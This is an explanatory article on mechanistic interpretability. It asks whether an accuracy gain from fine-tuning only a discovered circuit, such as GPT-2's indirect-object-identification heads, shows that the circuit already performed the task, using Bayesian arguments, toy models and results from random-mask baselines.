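# Does successful fine-tuning of a circuit show that the circuit performs the task?

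## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to fine-tune only that circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts do. Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small set of parts that carries out a particular task, such as working out which of two people a sentence is about to name. Some then fine-tune only the circuit, which means they train its parts further and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The network often gets better at the task. Whether this improvement confirms that the circuit was already doing the task depends on how researchers pick out a circuit and on what the training changes.

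### Components and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately.

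Heads and MLP layers do not overwrite the vector. They read it, compute something from it, and add the result back. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, also do, one layer amounts to

$$x' = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

where $x$ is the vector that enters the layer and $x''$ the vector that leaves it. At the top of the stack, the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token, called a logit. Since each step is an addition, the final vector is the original one plus a contribution from every head and every MLP layer. That is why researchers can remove or replace a single contribution and watch what happens to the output.

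A *component* is any part of a model that researchers can switch off or train separately, whether an attention head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron inside an MLP layer. A head has four weight matrices. Its query and key matrices determine which tokens it reads from, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them. An MLP neuron has input weights, which determine the pattern it responds to in the residual stream, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the stream when that pattern is present.

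### An example: indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model continues with "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

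Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph. The nodes are its components, and the edges are the routes by which the output of one component reaches the input of another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit for IOI has 26 heads, and the main ones work roughly like this:

1. At the second "John", *Duplicate Token Heads* look back to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where.
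2. At the end of the sentence, *S-Inhibition Heads* pick up that signal and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. *Name Mover Heads* copy whichever name they attend to into the output, and with "John" suppressed, that name is "Mary".

The statement that these 26 heads implement IOI in GPT-2 small is a *circuit claim*, meaning a claim that a particular circuit performs a particular task in a particular model. Wang and colleagues looked only for attention heads and left the MLP layers running in nearly all of their experiments. When they switched off every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. So the 26 heads work as part of an otherwise intact model and cannot do the task alone.

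### Circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit backwards from the output, largely by hand. Later work has automated much of this process. Automated circuit discovery scores components or edges by their effect on a task and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

Finding a circuit usually starts with pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is an ordinary instance of the task, and the corrupted prompt has the same form but lacks the information that determines the answer. For IOI, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurs twice. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it swaps one name for a random name, the method looks for whatever makes the model rank the right name above a random one, which is not quite the same as producing the right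 name.

The next step is activation patching. An activation is the value that a component or edge takes on a given prompt. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the corrupted prompt, and lets the rest of the computation run. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" shrinks sharply, the activation carried information that the difference depended on. If nothing changes, it probably didn't, or another part of the model compensated.

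Patching each edge separately takes one run of the model per edge, which soon becomes too expensive. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace the separate runs with a gradient approximation. They score an edge $e$ by

$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L$ is the measure of task performance, for instance the logit difference. The factor $e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}}$ is the change in the edge's signal between the two prompts, and $\partial L / \partial e_{\text{clean}}$ is the sensitivity of $L$ to small changes in that signal on the clean prompt. Their product estimates how much patching the edge would change $L$. An edge scores near zero if its signal is the same on both prompts or if the output is insensitive to the difference. Syed and colleagues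 average each edge's score over many prompt pairs and keep the $k$ edges whose averages have the largest absolute values. For each pair, two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and one backward pass (the computation that yields the gradients) are enough to score every edge.

The approximation is rough because it assumes that scaling up the effect of a small nudge gives the effect of full replacement. When Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with true patching on a small model, the match was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates tended to exaggerate the effects. Even so, the resulting circuits overlapped well with circuits found by hand. Other discovery methods have other tradeoffs, and they don't always return the same circuit.

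### Faithfulness and knockout effect

Researchers test a candidate circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative. The crudest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary and that later components may rely on the usual average output, so they use the average over a set of sentences that lack the task's information. A third option is the component's output on a corrupted prompt.

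*Faithfulness* is how much of the full model's task behaviour remains when only the circuit is left intact. Mueller and colleagues write it as

$$f(C) = \frac{P(C) - P(\varnothing)}{P(N) - P(\varnothing)}$$

where $P$ is task performance, $C$ the circuit with everything else ablated, $N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs as the whole model does, and 0 means that it does no better than nothing at all. Wang and colleagues used a simpler comparison and found that their circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

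The *knockout effect* is how far performance falls when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model is left running. It tests whether the circuit is necessary for the task, whereas faithfulness tests whether it is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) draws the same distinction for single activations. A circuit can have either property without the other.

If a model has two separate circuits that can each do a task alone, each circuit has high faithfulness, because the model can still do the task when only that circuit is kept. But its knockout effect is close to zero, because the other circuit takes over when it is ablated. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as OR logic. GPT-2 small does something similar. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other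 heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. With AND logic, a task needs two sets of components together. Removing either set ruins performance, so its knockout effect is large, but neither can do the task alone, so its faithfulness is low.

Both patterns appear in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, in which Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits of attention heads in small Llama and Qwen models. In one check, they ablated heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by setting them to zero while the model labelled texts as negative, neutral or positive. The discovered circuit had a faithfulness of 63.95% and a knockout effect of 16.04%. Choosing by faithfulness alone would have picked the wrong heads, because an equally large set that the discovery method had scored as nearly irrelevant had a higher faithfulness, 69.90%, but a knockout effect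 of only 5.59%.

Part of the explanation may lie in the formula. Nur'aini and colleagues compute faithfulness as a plain ratio,

$$\text{Faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc(only } C \text{ intact)}}{\text{Acc(full model)}}, \qquad \text{Knockout} = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc(full model)} - \text{Acc(}C\text{ ablated)}}{\text{Acc(full model)}}$$

and a ratio of accuracies does not start at zero. With three labels, blind guessing gets about a third right. If the full model is only 39% accurate, as their smaller Llama model was on Buginese before any training, a gutted model that merely guesses would score about 85% on faithfulness. Their sets of non-circuit heads scored between 82% and 88% on that language. Nur'aini and colleagues themselves treat the knockout effect as the more diagnostic number when they set heads to zero.

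A Qwen model showed the opposite pattern when tested on whether one English sentence follows from another. The circuit's knockout effect was 43.74%, so the heads mattered, but its faithfulness was 52.48%, not far above chance.

### Training only the circuit

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small set of examples of one task. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, all the numbers in its weight matrices. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are. The gradient $g$ gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss,

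$$\theta := \theta - \eta\, g$$

and repeats, with the learning rate $\eta$ setting the size of the step. (Circuit discovery also uses gradients, but with respect to activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. Training uses gradients with respect to parameters, which stay the same for all prompts until a training step changes them.)

In circuit-targeted fine-tuning only the circuit's parameters may change. The usual device is a *gradient mask* $m$, a list with a 1 for each parameter that belongs to the circuit and a 0 for every other:

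$$\theta := \theta - \eta\,(m \odot g)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, so a parameter with a 0 in the mask does not change. Masking is not specific to circuits. *Gradient-based Parameter Selection for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2023) uses the same kind of mask for individual parameters throughout the network. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) applies gradients for 50 steps, only to components that promote the correct next token in a language model's mathematical reasoning. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides software that identifies which slices of the weight matrices belong to the top-scoring components, and the user builds the mask from them.

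Fine-tuning "only the circuit" can change more of the model's computation than the circuit itself. Edges have no parameters, so a mask can select heads or neurons but not the connections between them. A head also uses the same weights at every position in the text. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, but training it would require updating 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, and the changes would apply at every position. Nur'aini and colleagues also train the LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the vectors between components and belong to no particular head. The frozen components keep their weights, but their outputs can change when the trained heads change their inputs.

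Full fine-tuning is the same procedure with a 1 everywhere in the mask. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, takes a different route. The method, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes all the original weights and trains small additional matrices beside them. If $W_0$ is a frozen weight matrix, the model uses $W_0 + BA$ in its place, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the parameter count as $r\,(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$, where $r$ is the narrow dimension (the rank). For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, that comes to 65,536 trained numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Nur'aini and colleagues report the following budgets for a Llama model with about 1.2 billion parameters:

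| Method | What the training changes | Trained parameters | Share of full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | 1,235.81 million | 100% |
| Circuit-targeted fine-tuning | About 63 of 512 heads, plus LayerNorm | 29.10 million | 2.355% |
| LoRA (rank 8) | Added matrices beside the query and value weights in every layer | 0.852 million | 0.069% |

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than circuit-targeted fine-tuning, but adding the product $BA$ to a weight matrix generally changes every entry, and LoRA does this in every layer. The circuit mask leaves most of the model's weight matrices unchanged.

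Fine-tuning only a circuit changes fewer parameters, which makes the update easier to inspect and undo. It may also limit forgetting, the loss of other abilities during training. Forgetting can be severe. After full fine-tuning on sentiment in regional languages of Indonesia, the same Llama model's accuracy at recognising emotions in Indonesian tweets fell from 41% to 6%. *Retention* is how well other abilities survive training.

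None of these aims requires the circuit claim to be true. A mask can make 2.355% of the parameters trainable wherever they are in the model, and researchers can measure retention by testing the trained model on other tasks, whatever the chosen heads did before training. Nur'aini and colleagues describe their circuits as useful places to update, "not exhaustive explanations of model behavior". But their reason for choosing these heads over others depends on the claim. They argue that if the heads capture a mechanism for the task, updating them should give more control than updating the whole model.

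## Why would a gain from tuning a circuit count as evidence for it?

Nur'aini and colleagues reason from the circuit claim to the choice of which heads to train. Once the training has worked, it is tempting to run the argument backwards. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose that these components implement the task.
2. Then training them on the task should improve the model's performance.
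3. Researchers train them, and performance improves.
4. So the components implement the task.

As a deduction, this fails because it has the form "if P then Q; Q; therefore P" (affirming the consequent), and Q may be true for reasons unrelated to P. Suppose a company sends its warehouse staff on a course in handling complaints, and customers then find that the company handles complaints better. This doesn't show that the warehouse staff handled complaints before the course, since they may have started afterwards.

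Step 2 is also uncertain, because training the right components can fail if the learning rate is wrong or the model has no room to improve. GPT-2 small already gets nearly every IOI sentence right, so training its IOI circuit could hardly help, even if the circuit claim is accurate.

Scientists often treat a successful prediction as evidence for a theory, and they are right to do so when the prediction would probably have failed if the theory were false. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. Its questions about validation include whether mechanistic explanations can help achieve engineering goals, and whether they can do so better than black-box baselines, which ignore the model's internals. Beating a baseline is the stricter test, since a false explanation may still lead to a method that works.

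### Four conclusions of different strength

"The circuit is real" can mean several things, and they make different predictions.

| Conclusion | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The components are a usable place to train | Training them on the task raises performance. Nothing follows about what they did before. |
| The model's performance depends on them | Ablating them in the original model lowers performance. |
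| They implement the task | Each component does a particular job in the original model, and interfering with that job changes later steps in a predictable way. |
| They alone implement the task | The original model performs as well as before when only these components are intact, and loses the ability when they are ablated. No other components can take over. |

If a circuit is a usable place to train, tuning it should produce a gain. The other three conclusions are about the original model and need further evidence.

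Ablation can show that performance depends on a component without showing what the component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and illustrate it with an experiment on zebra finches. The birds' singing breaks down at once when experimenters suddenly silence one brain region, but recovers after they permanently destroy it. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect doesn't reliably show what the region itself does.

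Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the operation they think a component performs and work out what else should follow. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads supposedly keep the Name Mover Heads from attending to "John". If so, ablating them should make the Name Mover Heads attend to "John" more. A higher score after training does not test this prediction about a specific intermediate step.

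Showing that components implement a task *alone* takes another kind of experiment. Hu and colleagues describe one on mice, in which a motor area on both sides of the brain is active while the animal prepares a movement during a waiting period. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Apparently either side could maintain the preparation and restore the other side's activity. A researcher who studied only the left side might have described its role correctly and still been wrong to think that it did the job alone.

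The four conclusions can't be strictly ranked from weakest to strongest, because components can implement a task without performance depending much on them. For example, when researchers ablate GPT-2 small's Name Mover Heads, backup heads take over.

### How far a gain should raise confidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Write $H$ for the circuit claim, read as "these components implement the task", and $E$ for the result of the experiment:

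$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

The probabilities in this example are illustrative, not measured. Start undecided, with $P(H) = 0.5$. Suppose that tuning the components would produce a gain with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. After a gain,

$$P(H \mid \text{gain}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 0.51$$

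The gain barely changes the probability. Even ten independent gains of this kind would raise it only to 0.63. A finding by Nur'aini and colleagues gives some reason to set the second number as high as 0.90. They found that training random heads from outside the circuit, or the heads that their discovery method rated least relevant, can also improve accuracy.

Now suppose that the researchers also train a *matched control*, an equally large set of components chosen in another way, using the same data and settings. Let the circuit beat the control by a clear margin with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Then

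$$P(H \mid \text{beats control}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.86$$

This result is much better evidence for the circuit claim than a plain gain is, even though it is less likely if the claim is true (0.6 against 0.95). The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the result's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. That ratio is 6 here and about 1.06 for the plain gain.

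The 0.1 applies only if the circuit comes out ahead by a clear margin. If the two sets are equally good places to train, the circuit will come out slightly ahead by luck about half the time. Replacing 0.1 with 0.5 gives a posterior of only 0.55. The 0.1 would also be too low if circuit discovery tends to pick components that are easy to train for some other reason, such as the output being unusually sensitive to them.

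A failure to beat the control is evidence against the claim. On the same numbers, a failure has probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false, so it lowers the posterior to 0.31. *CircuitKIT* (2026), the paper on Seth and colleagues' toolkit, reports such a failure, with no overall difference in task accuracy between training circuits and training random selections of the same size.

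### The case for the inference

People who tune circuits have a reason to think that a gain would be less likely if the circuit claim were false. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* builds on earlier findings, including a study of how models track entities in a text, that fine-tuning often strengthens circuits a model already has instead of building new ones. If improvement always worked this way, training components outside the circuit would achieve little, and $P(\text{gain} \mid \neg H)$ would be low. Zhang and colleagues similarly write in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that if the chosen part of the model "does not capture the causal mechanism", training may fall short of its target, shift the behaviour to other parts or cause brittle side effects.

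Li and colleagues (2025) take a related view in *Fine-tuning Is Subgraph Search*, arguing that fine-tuning amounts to identifying a subgraph of the model that is relevant to the task. This fits the idea that a small part of the model drives its performance on the task. But even if training does find a relevant subgraph, that subgraph may not have been doing the task before training.

The strengthening premise has a similar gap. Ordinary fine-tuning can change much of the model, so it can show where improvement tends to happen. A gradient mask lets only the chosen components change, so any improvement has to come from changes to them, whether or not they did the task before.

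The premise may also hold only for some tasks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that the earlier studies either used tasks that the models already did well or fine-tuned on general data. They chose five kinds of mathematical problem on which accuracy before training was between 15.7% and 39.75%. Full fine-tuning raised it to between 79.2% and 100%. They then ran circuit discovery at successive points during training with LoRA. The circuits kept mostly the same components, but the connections between them changed considerably, so training did more than strengthen the existing circuits. On the three tasks they highlight, the connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components.

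In their results, the circuit for addition and subtraction had a faithfulness of 77.52% before training, and most of the others were above 80%, even though the model did the tasks badly. This is possible because a faithful circuit also reproduces the model's failures. If a model gets most sums wrong, it is unclear what it would mean for a circuit in it to have "implemented addition". A large gain from a low starting point suggests that the training method works, but it also makes it less likely that the model already had a working mechanism to strengthen.

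A possible answer comes from *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, which argues that several mechanisms compete inside a model, some sound and some adding noise, so a model can be able to solve a problem and still get it wrong. Training could then strengthen the sound mechanism. This is plausible for models that already solve many of the problems, but the gain doesn't show that the sound mechanism existed before training, so that needs separate evidence.

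### How papers word their conclusions

Papers that report such gains differ in how much they conclude from them, and *Constructive Circuit Amplification* concludes the most. It reports that updating 0.17% of one model's components improved accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems by 7.4 percentage points, and takes this to suggest that a small subset of components is "primarily responsible for correct reasoning" on those problems. It also describes the method as updating only "the sparse subnetwork that implements" the model's skills. The gain shows that training these components can improve accuracy, but "responsible" and "implements" are claims about what the components did before training.

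Wang, Hu and colleagues' conclusion is about usefulness: "Circuits can in turn improve fine-tuning with higher accuracy and parameter efficiency". They tested a version of LoRA that trains every layer but gives a higher rank, and so more trainable parameters, to the five layers where the circuit's edges change most. On sums with numbers up to 300, it reached 82.7% accuracy, against 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. This control of the same size makes the result much better evidence than a gain alone. However, they chose the layers by comparing the circuit before and after fine-tuning. The result therefore supports putting extra capacity where training changes the circuit most, but it doesn't show whether the original circuit did the task.

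In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) support their mechanism with experiments they ran before any fine-tuning, so the case for it doesn't depend on the gain. They compared prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions in which "nothing" replaced "plus", and found that fewer than 5% of the attention heads in Llama 2 models had a large effect on the answer. Knocking out the key heads and MLP layers reduced accuracy by around 70%. They also found that the heads attended mainly to the numbers and the operator, and that the outputs of the later MLP layers moved closer to the correct answer. They then fine-tuned as few as 32 of 1,024 heads, which they describe as "closely associated with mathematical abilities", and report that mathematical performance improved.

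### What formal tests of a circuit measure

The *circuit hypothesis* is the thesis that language models perform tasks through small, identifiable circuits. Each claim that a particular circuit performs a task is an instance of it. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) set out three properties of an ideal circuit and develop a statistical test for each. The circuit should perform as well as the original model (mechanism preservation), removing it should remove the model's ability to perform the task (mechanism localization), and it should contain no redundant edges (minimality).

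For preservation, they compare the circuit with the full model example by example. Write $s(C)$ for the score on one example when only the circuit is intact and $s(N)$ for the full network's score. The two count as equivalent if each is about equally likely to beat the other:

$$\left| \Pr\big(s(C) > s(N)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < \epsilon$$

With their tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the circuit has to outscore the full model on between 40% and 60% of examples. For the localization test, they ablate the circuit and check whether the remainder's scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores. If the remainder still tends to do better on examples where the full model does well, it retains some of the relevant information. For minimality, they add random paths to the circuit and measure how much the score changes when they remove one of the added edges. An edge of the original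 circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it does not change the score noticeably more than removing one of these presumably irrelevant edges.

Shi and colleagues ran the tests on six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known, and both passed all three tests. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Of these, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed localization and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed minimality. The IOI circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year in sentences about dates failed all three tests. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

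These standards are demanding, and meeting them would come close to showing that the components *alone* implement the task. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the circuits with random ones. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so it is far from arbitrary. Ablating it also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size. But when they ablated by replacing activations with values from corrupted prompts, ablating the IOI circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model, and they conclude that the effect of knocking out a circuit is not enough by itself to judge it.

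A gain after tuning tests none of the three properties directly. All of Shi and colleagues' tests ablate parts of a model whose parameters stay fixed. Write $\theta$ for the parameters before training, $\theta'$ for those after it, and $P$ for performance on the task. The gain is

$$\text{gain} = P_{\theta'}(N) - P_{\theta}(N)$$

Both terms in the formula measure the full network with nothing ablated. Preservation depends on how the circuit performs by itself under $\theta$, localization depends on how the rest of the model performs without the circuit, and minimality depends on what happens when single edges are removed. The formula includes none of these quantities, so tuning could produce the same ten-point gain whether the circuit passes every test or fails them all.

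Researchers could run the tests on the tuned model instead, but the results would then describe a model with parameters $\theta'$. A circuit might pass because the training had taught its components the task.

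## How can training improve a task through components that did not perform it?

A masked training step lowers the loss by changing whichever parameters the mask leaves trainable. The previous role of those parameters affects the step only through their gradients, and a component can have a large gradient on a task it never contributed to. Nur'aini and colleagues distinguish two ways tuning can help. *Mechanism editing* is improvement from changing components that already performed the task. *Capacity recruitment* is improvement from training components to perform the task when they did not do so before.

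### What one masked step does to the loss

For a small change $\Delta$ to the parameters, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each parameter's gradient times its change:

$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \sum_i g_i \Delta_i$$

A masked step sets $\Delta_i = -\eta\, g_i$ for every parameter in the trainable set $S$ and $\Delta_i = 0$ for the rest. Substituting this gives

$$L(\theta') - L(\theta) \approx -\eta \sum_{i \in S} g_i^2$$

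Squares are never negative, so a small enough step lowers the loss unless every gradient in $S$ is zero. The formula does not depend on whether the parameters in $S$ belong to a circuit, or on the effect of ablating them.

The approximation leaves out a second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_S^\top H g_S$, where $g_S$ is the masked gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradients change with the parameters. If $\eta$ is too large, this term can outweigh the first-order decrease and raise the loss. Many researchers use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each gradient by its typical size. With Adam, the first-order decrease is closer to $\eta \sum_{i \in S} |g_i|$, which is also positive whenever some gradient in $S$ is non-zero. In either case, the result applies to the loss on the training examples, and accuracy on new examples may not improve.

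### Why a component that did nothing can have a large gradient

Take one MLP neuron. On a given token it has an activation $h$ and adds $h\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is the vector of its output weights. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream at the point where the neuron writes. By the chain rule, the gradient for the output weights on that token is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = h\,\delta$$

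Setting the neuron's output to zero would change the loss by about $-h\, w^\top \delta$. This change depends directly on $w$, which is what the neuron currently writes, while the gradient depends on $w$ only through $\delta$. If $w$ is close to zero, or points in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, ablating the neuron has almost no effect on the loss. Training can still change the loss quickly by changing what the neuron writes.

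This can often happen because every component adds to the same residual stream, so a later component can supply what an earlier one left out. Suppose that the Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit wrote "Mary" too weakly. An MLP neuron in the last layer might respond to female names in general and have no effect on which of two names the model predicts. If the neuron is active whenever the heads have copied "Mary" to the final position, training can adjust its output weights until it adds to the logit for "Mary". The model then does better at IOI, even though the Name Mover Heads haven't changed.

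### A toy model

The smallest example has two components that read the same input $x$. The first outputs $ax$ and the second outputs $bx$, so the model outputs $(a+b)x$. The target is $2x$. At the start, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the first component produces the model's entire output, $x$, which is half the target.

With squared error, and inputs scaled so that the average of $x^2$ is 1, the loss and its gradients are

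$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b - 2)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = a + b - 2$$

Both gradients start at $-1$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on $a$ alone moves it to 1.1, and one step on $b$ alone moves it to 0.1. In both cases the output becomes $1.1x$ and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.405, close to the drop of 0.1 that the first-order formula predicts. Each later step closes a tenth of the remaining gap in both cases, so the two loss curves are identical, with about 12% of the gap left after 20 steps.

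Ablation shows the difference between them:

| | Output | Output with the first component ablated | Output with the second component ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $x$ | $0$ | $x$ |
| After training only $a$ | $2x$ | $0$ | $2x$ |
| After training only $b$ | $2x$ | $x$ | $x$ |

Training $a$ is mechanism editing and training $b$ is capacity recruitment. Ablating the second component changes nothing before training, but removes half the output after only that component has been trained. A researcher who ran the ablation only on the tuned model would correctly conclude that the second component matters, but would be wrong to think that it mattered before training.

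If both components train together, $a$ ends at 1.5 and $b$ at 0.5, so half the improvement comes from editing and half from recruitment. Full fine-tuning of a real model probably also produces a mixture of the two.

### When rerouting fails

The second component could take over part of the task because it read the same input as the first. Suppose that it reads a different input $z$ instead, so that the model outputs $ax + bz$. The gradient for $b$ is now

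$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (a - 2)\,\overline{xz} + b\,\overline{z^2}$$

where the bars stand for averages over the data. At the start this equals $-\overline{xz}$. If $z$ is unrelated to $x$ and averages zero, then $\overline{xz}$ is zero as well. Single examples still have non-zero gradients, but they push $b$ up as much as down. Training $b$ achieves nothing at any learning rate, while training $a$ works as before.

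In a small training set, the average product of two independent inputs of this kind will not be exactly zero. With 25 examples, the size of the smallest training sets that Nur'aini and colleagues used, it will typically be about 0.2 or $-0.2$ by chance. Training $b$ would then fit this coincidence, lowering the training loss by about 4% and raising the loss on new data by about as much. A gain on held-out examples is therefore better evidence of access to useful information than a gain on the training set.

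Real components seldom fail this completely, because a head or neuron reads a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and only some combination of them has to be related to the missing part of the answer. But the last MLP layer can fail this way. An MLP layer works on each token separately, so the last one can use only what the heads have already brought to the final token. If they never brought information about which name occurred twice, training that MLP layer could not supply it. Training a head is less restricted, because it can change which tokens the head attends to.

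Rerouting also fails when $\delta$ is zero, because then nothing the component writes can affect the answer. Success on new examples thus shows that the trained components had, or could acquire, access to useful information and could influence the output. This can be interesting to learn about a model. For example, if training only the last MLP layer fixed a model's errors on IOI, the information about the names must have reached the final token. But many components may meet both conditions without performing the task.

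### Why discovery may favour places that learn quickly

A circuit might also train better than other components for a reason unrelated to the circuit claim. Attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut for circuit discovery, gives the neuron from the earlier example the score below. Next to it is the size of the neuron's weight gradient, squared, which determines how fast training its output weights lowers the loss:

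$$\text{score} = (h_{\text{corr}} - h)\, w^\top \delta, \qquad \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right\rVert^2 = h^2\, \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

The score and the first-order gain from training both contain $\delta$, the gradient backpropagated to the place where the neuron writes. If $\delta$ is ten times larger in one place than in another, with everything else equal, the score there is ten times larger and the first-order gain is a hundred times larger. A method that keeps the highest-scoring components therefore tends to keep components that learn quickly, whether or not they implement the task. The recommended default in Seth and colleagues' toolkit has the same form, except that it averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean activation.

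The problem remains when discovery and training use different measures, as they often do. Discovery might use the logit difference $d$ between the right and the wrong answer, while training uses cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the right answer becomes more probable. With only two possible answers, the cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-d})$, and its gradient on each example is the gradient of $d$ multiplied by minus the probability of the wrong answer. That factor is the same for every component, so on any one example, ranking the components by gradient size gives the same order under both measures.

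In the toy model, the second component has an attribution score of zero because it outputs nothing on any input, yet it learns exactly as fast as the first. So a high score requires a non-zero $\delta$, but a low score doesn't mean that a component is hard to train. A circuit could beat an average set of other components just because its own components have a non-zero $\delta$, and the other components could still improve the task.

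All the heads in one layer add their outputs to the stream at the same point, so they share the same $\delta$ at each token. $\delta$ therefore varies by layer and token position. A control set with the same number of heads in each layer as the circuit would remove much of the advantage. Some would remain because components that are highly active on the task's prompts also tend to have larger weight gradients.

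Some discovery methods use no gradients. Seth and colleagues include ACDC, which removes edges one at a time as long as task performance stays within a tolerance, and CD-T, which splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both forward through the model. Nur'aini and colleagues found their circuits with an adapted version of CD-T. Such methods avoid using the same gradient twice, but they still favour components that strongly influence the output, and that influence is one of the two things that make a component trainable.

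### Training random parameters

If a non-zero gradient is all that training needs, a random selection of parameters should work too. Let a random mask include each parameter with probability $p$. On average it captures a fraction $p$ of the summed squared gradients:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \in S} g_i^2\Big] = p \sum_i g_i^2$$

Fine-tuning only a fraction $p = 0.001$ of the parameters should lower the loss about a thousandth as much per step as full fine-tuning does at the same learning rate. Multiplying the learning rate by $1/p = 1{,}000$ would make up for this, provided that such large steps don't make training unstable.

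The idea that fine-tuning needs few trainable numbers goes back at least to Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020). As Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, describe that work, it used random projections to estimate a task's intrinsic dimension, the number of parameters needed to reach 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. Xu and Zhang themselves used plain random masks. They trained three OPT language models on 11 datasets, with 1,000 training examples from each, and drew the masks only from the query and value matrices of the attention heads. The average scores over the 11 datasets were:

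| What they trained | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| LoRA | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

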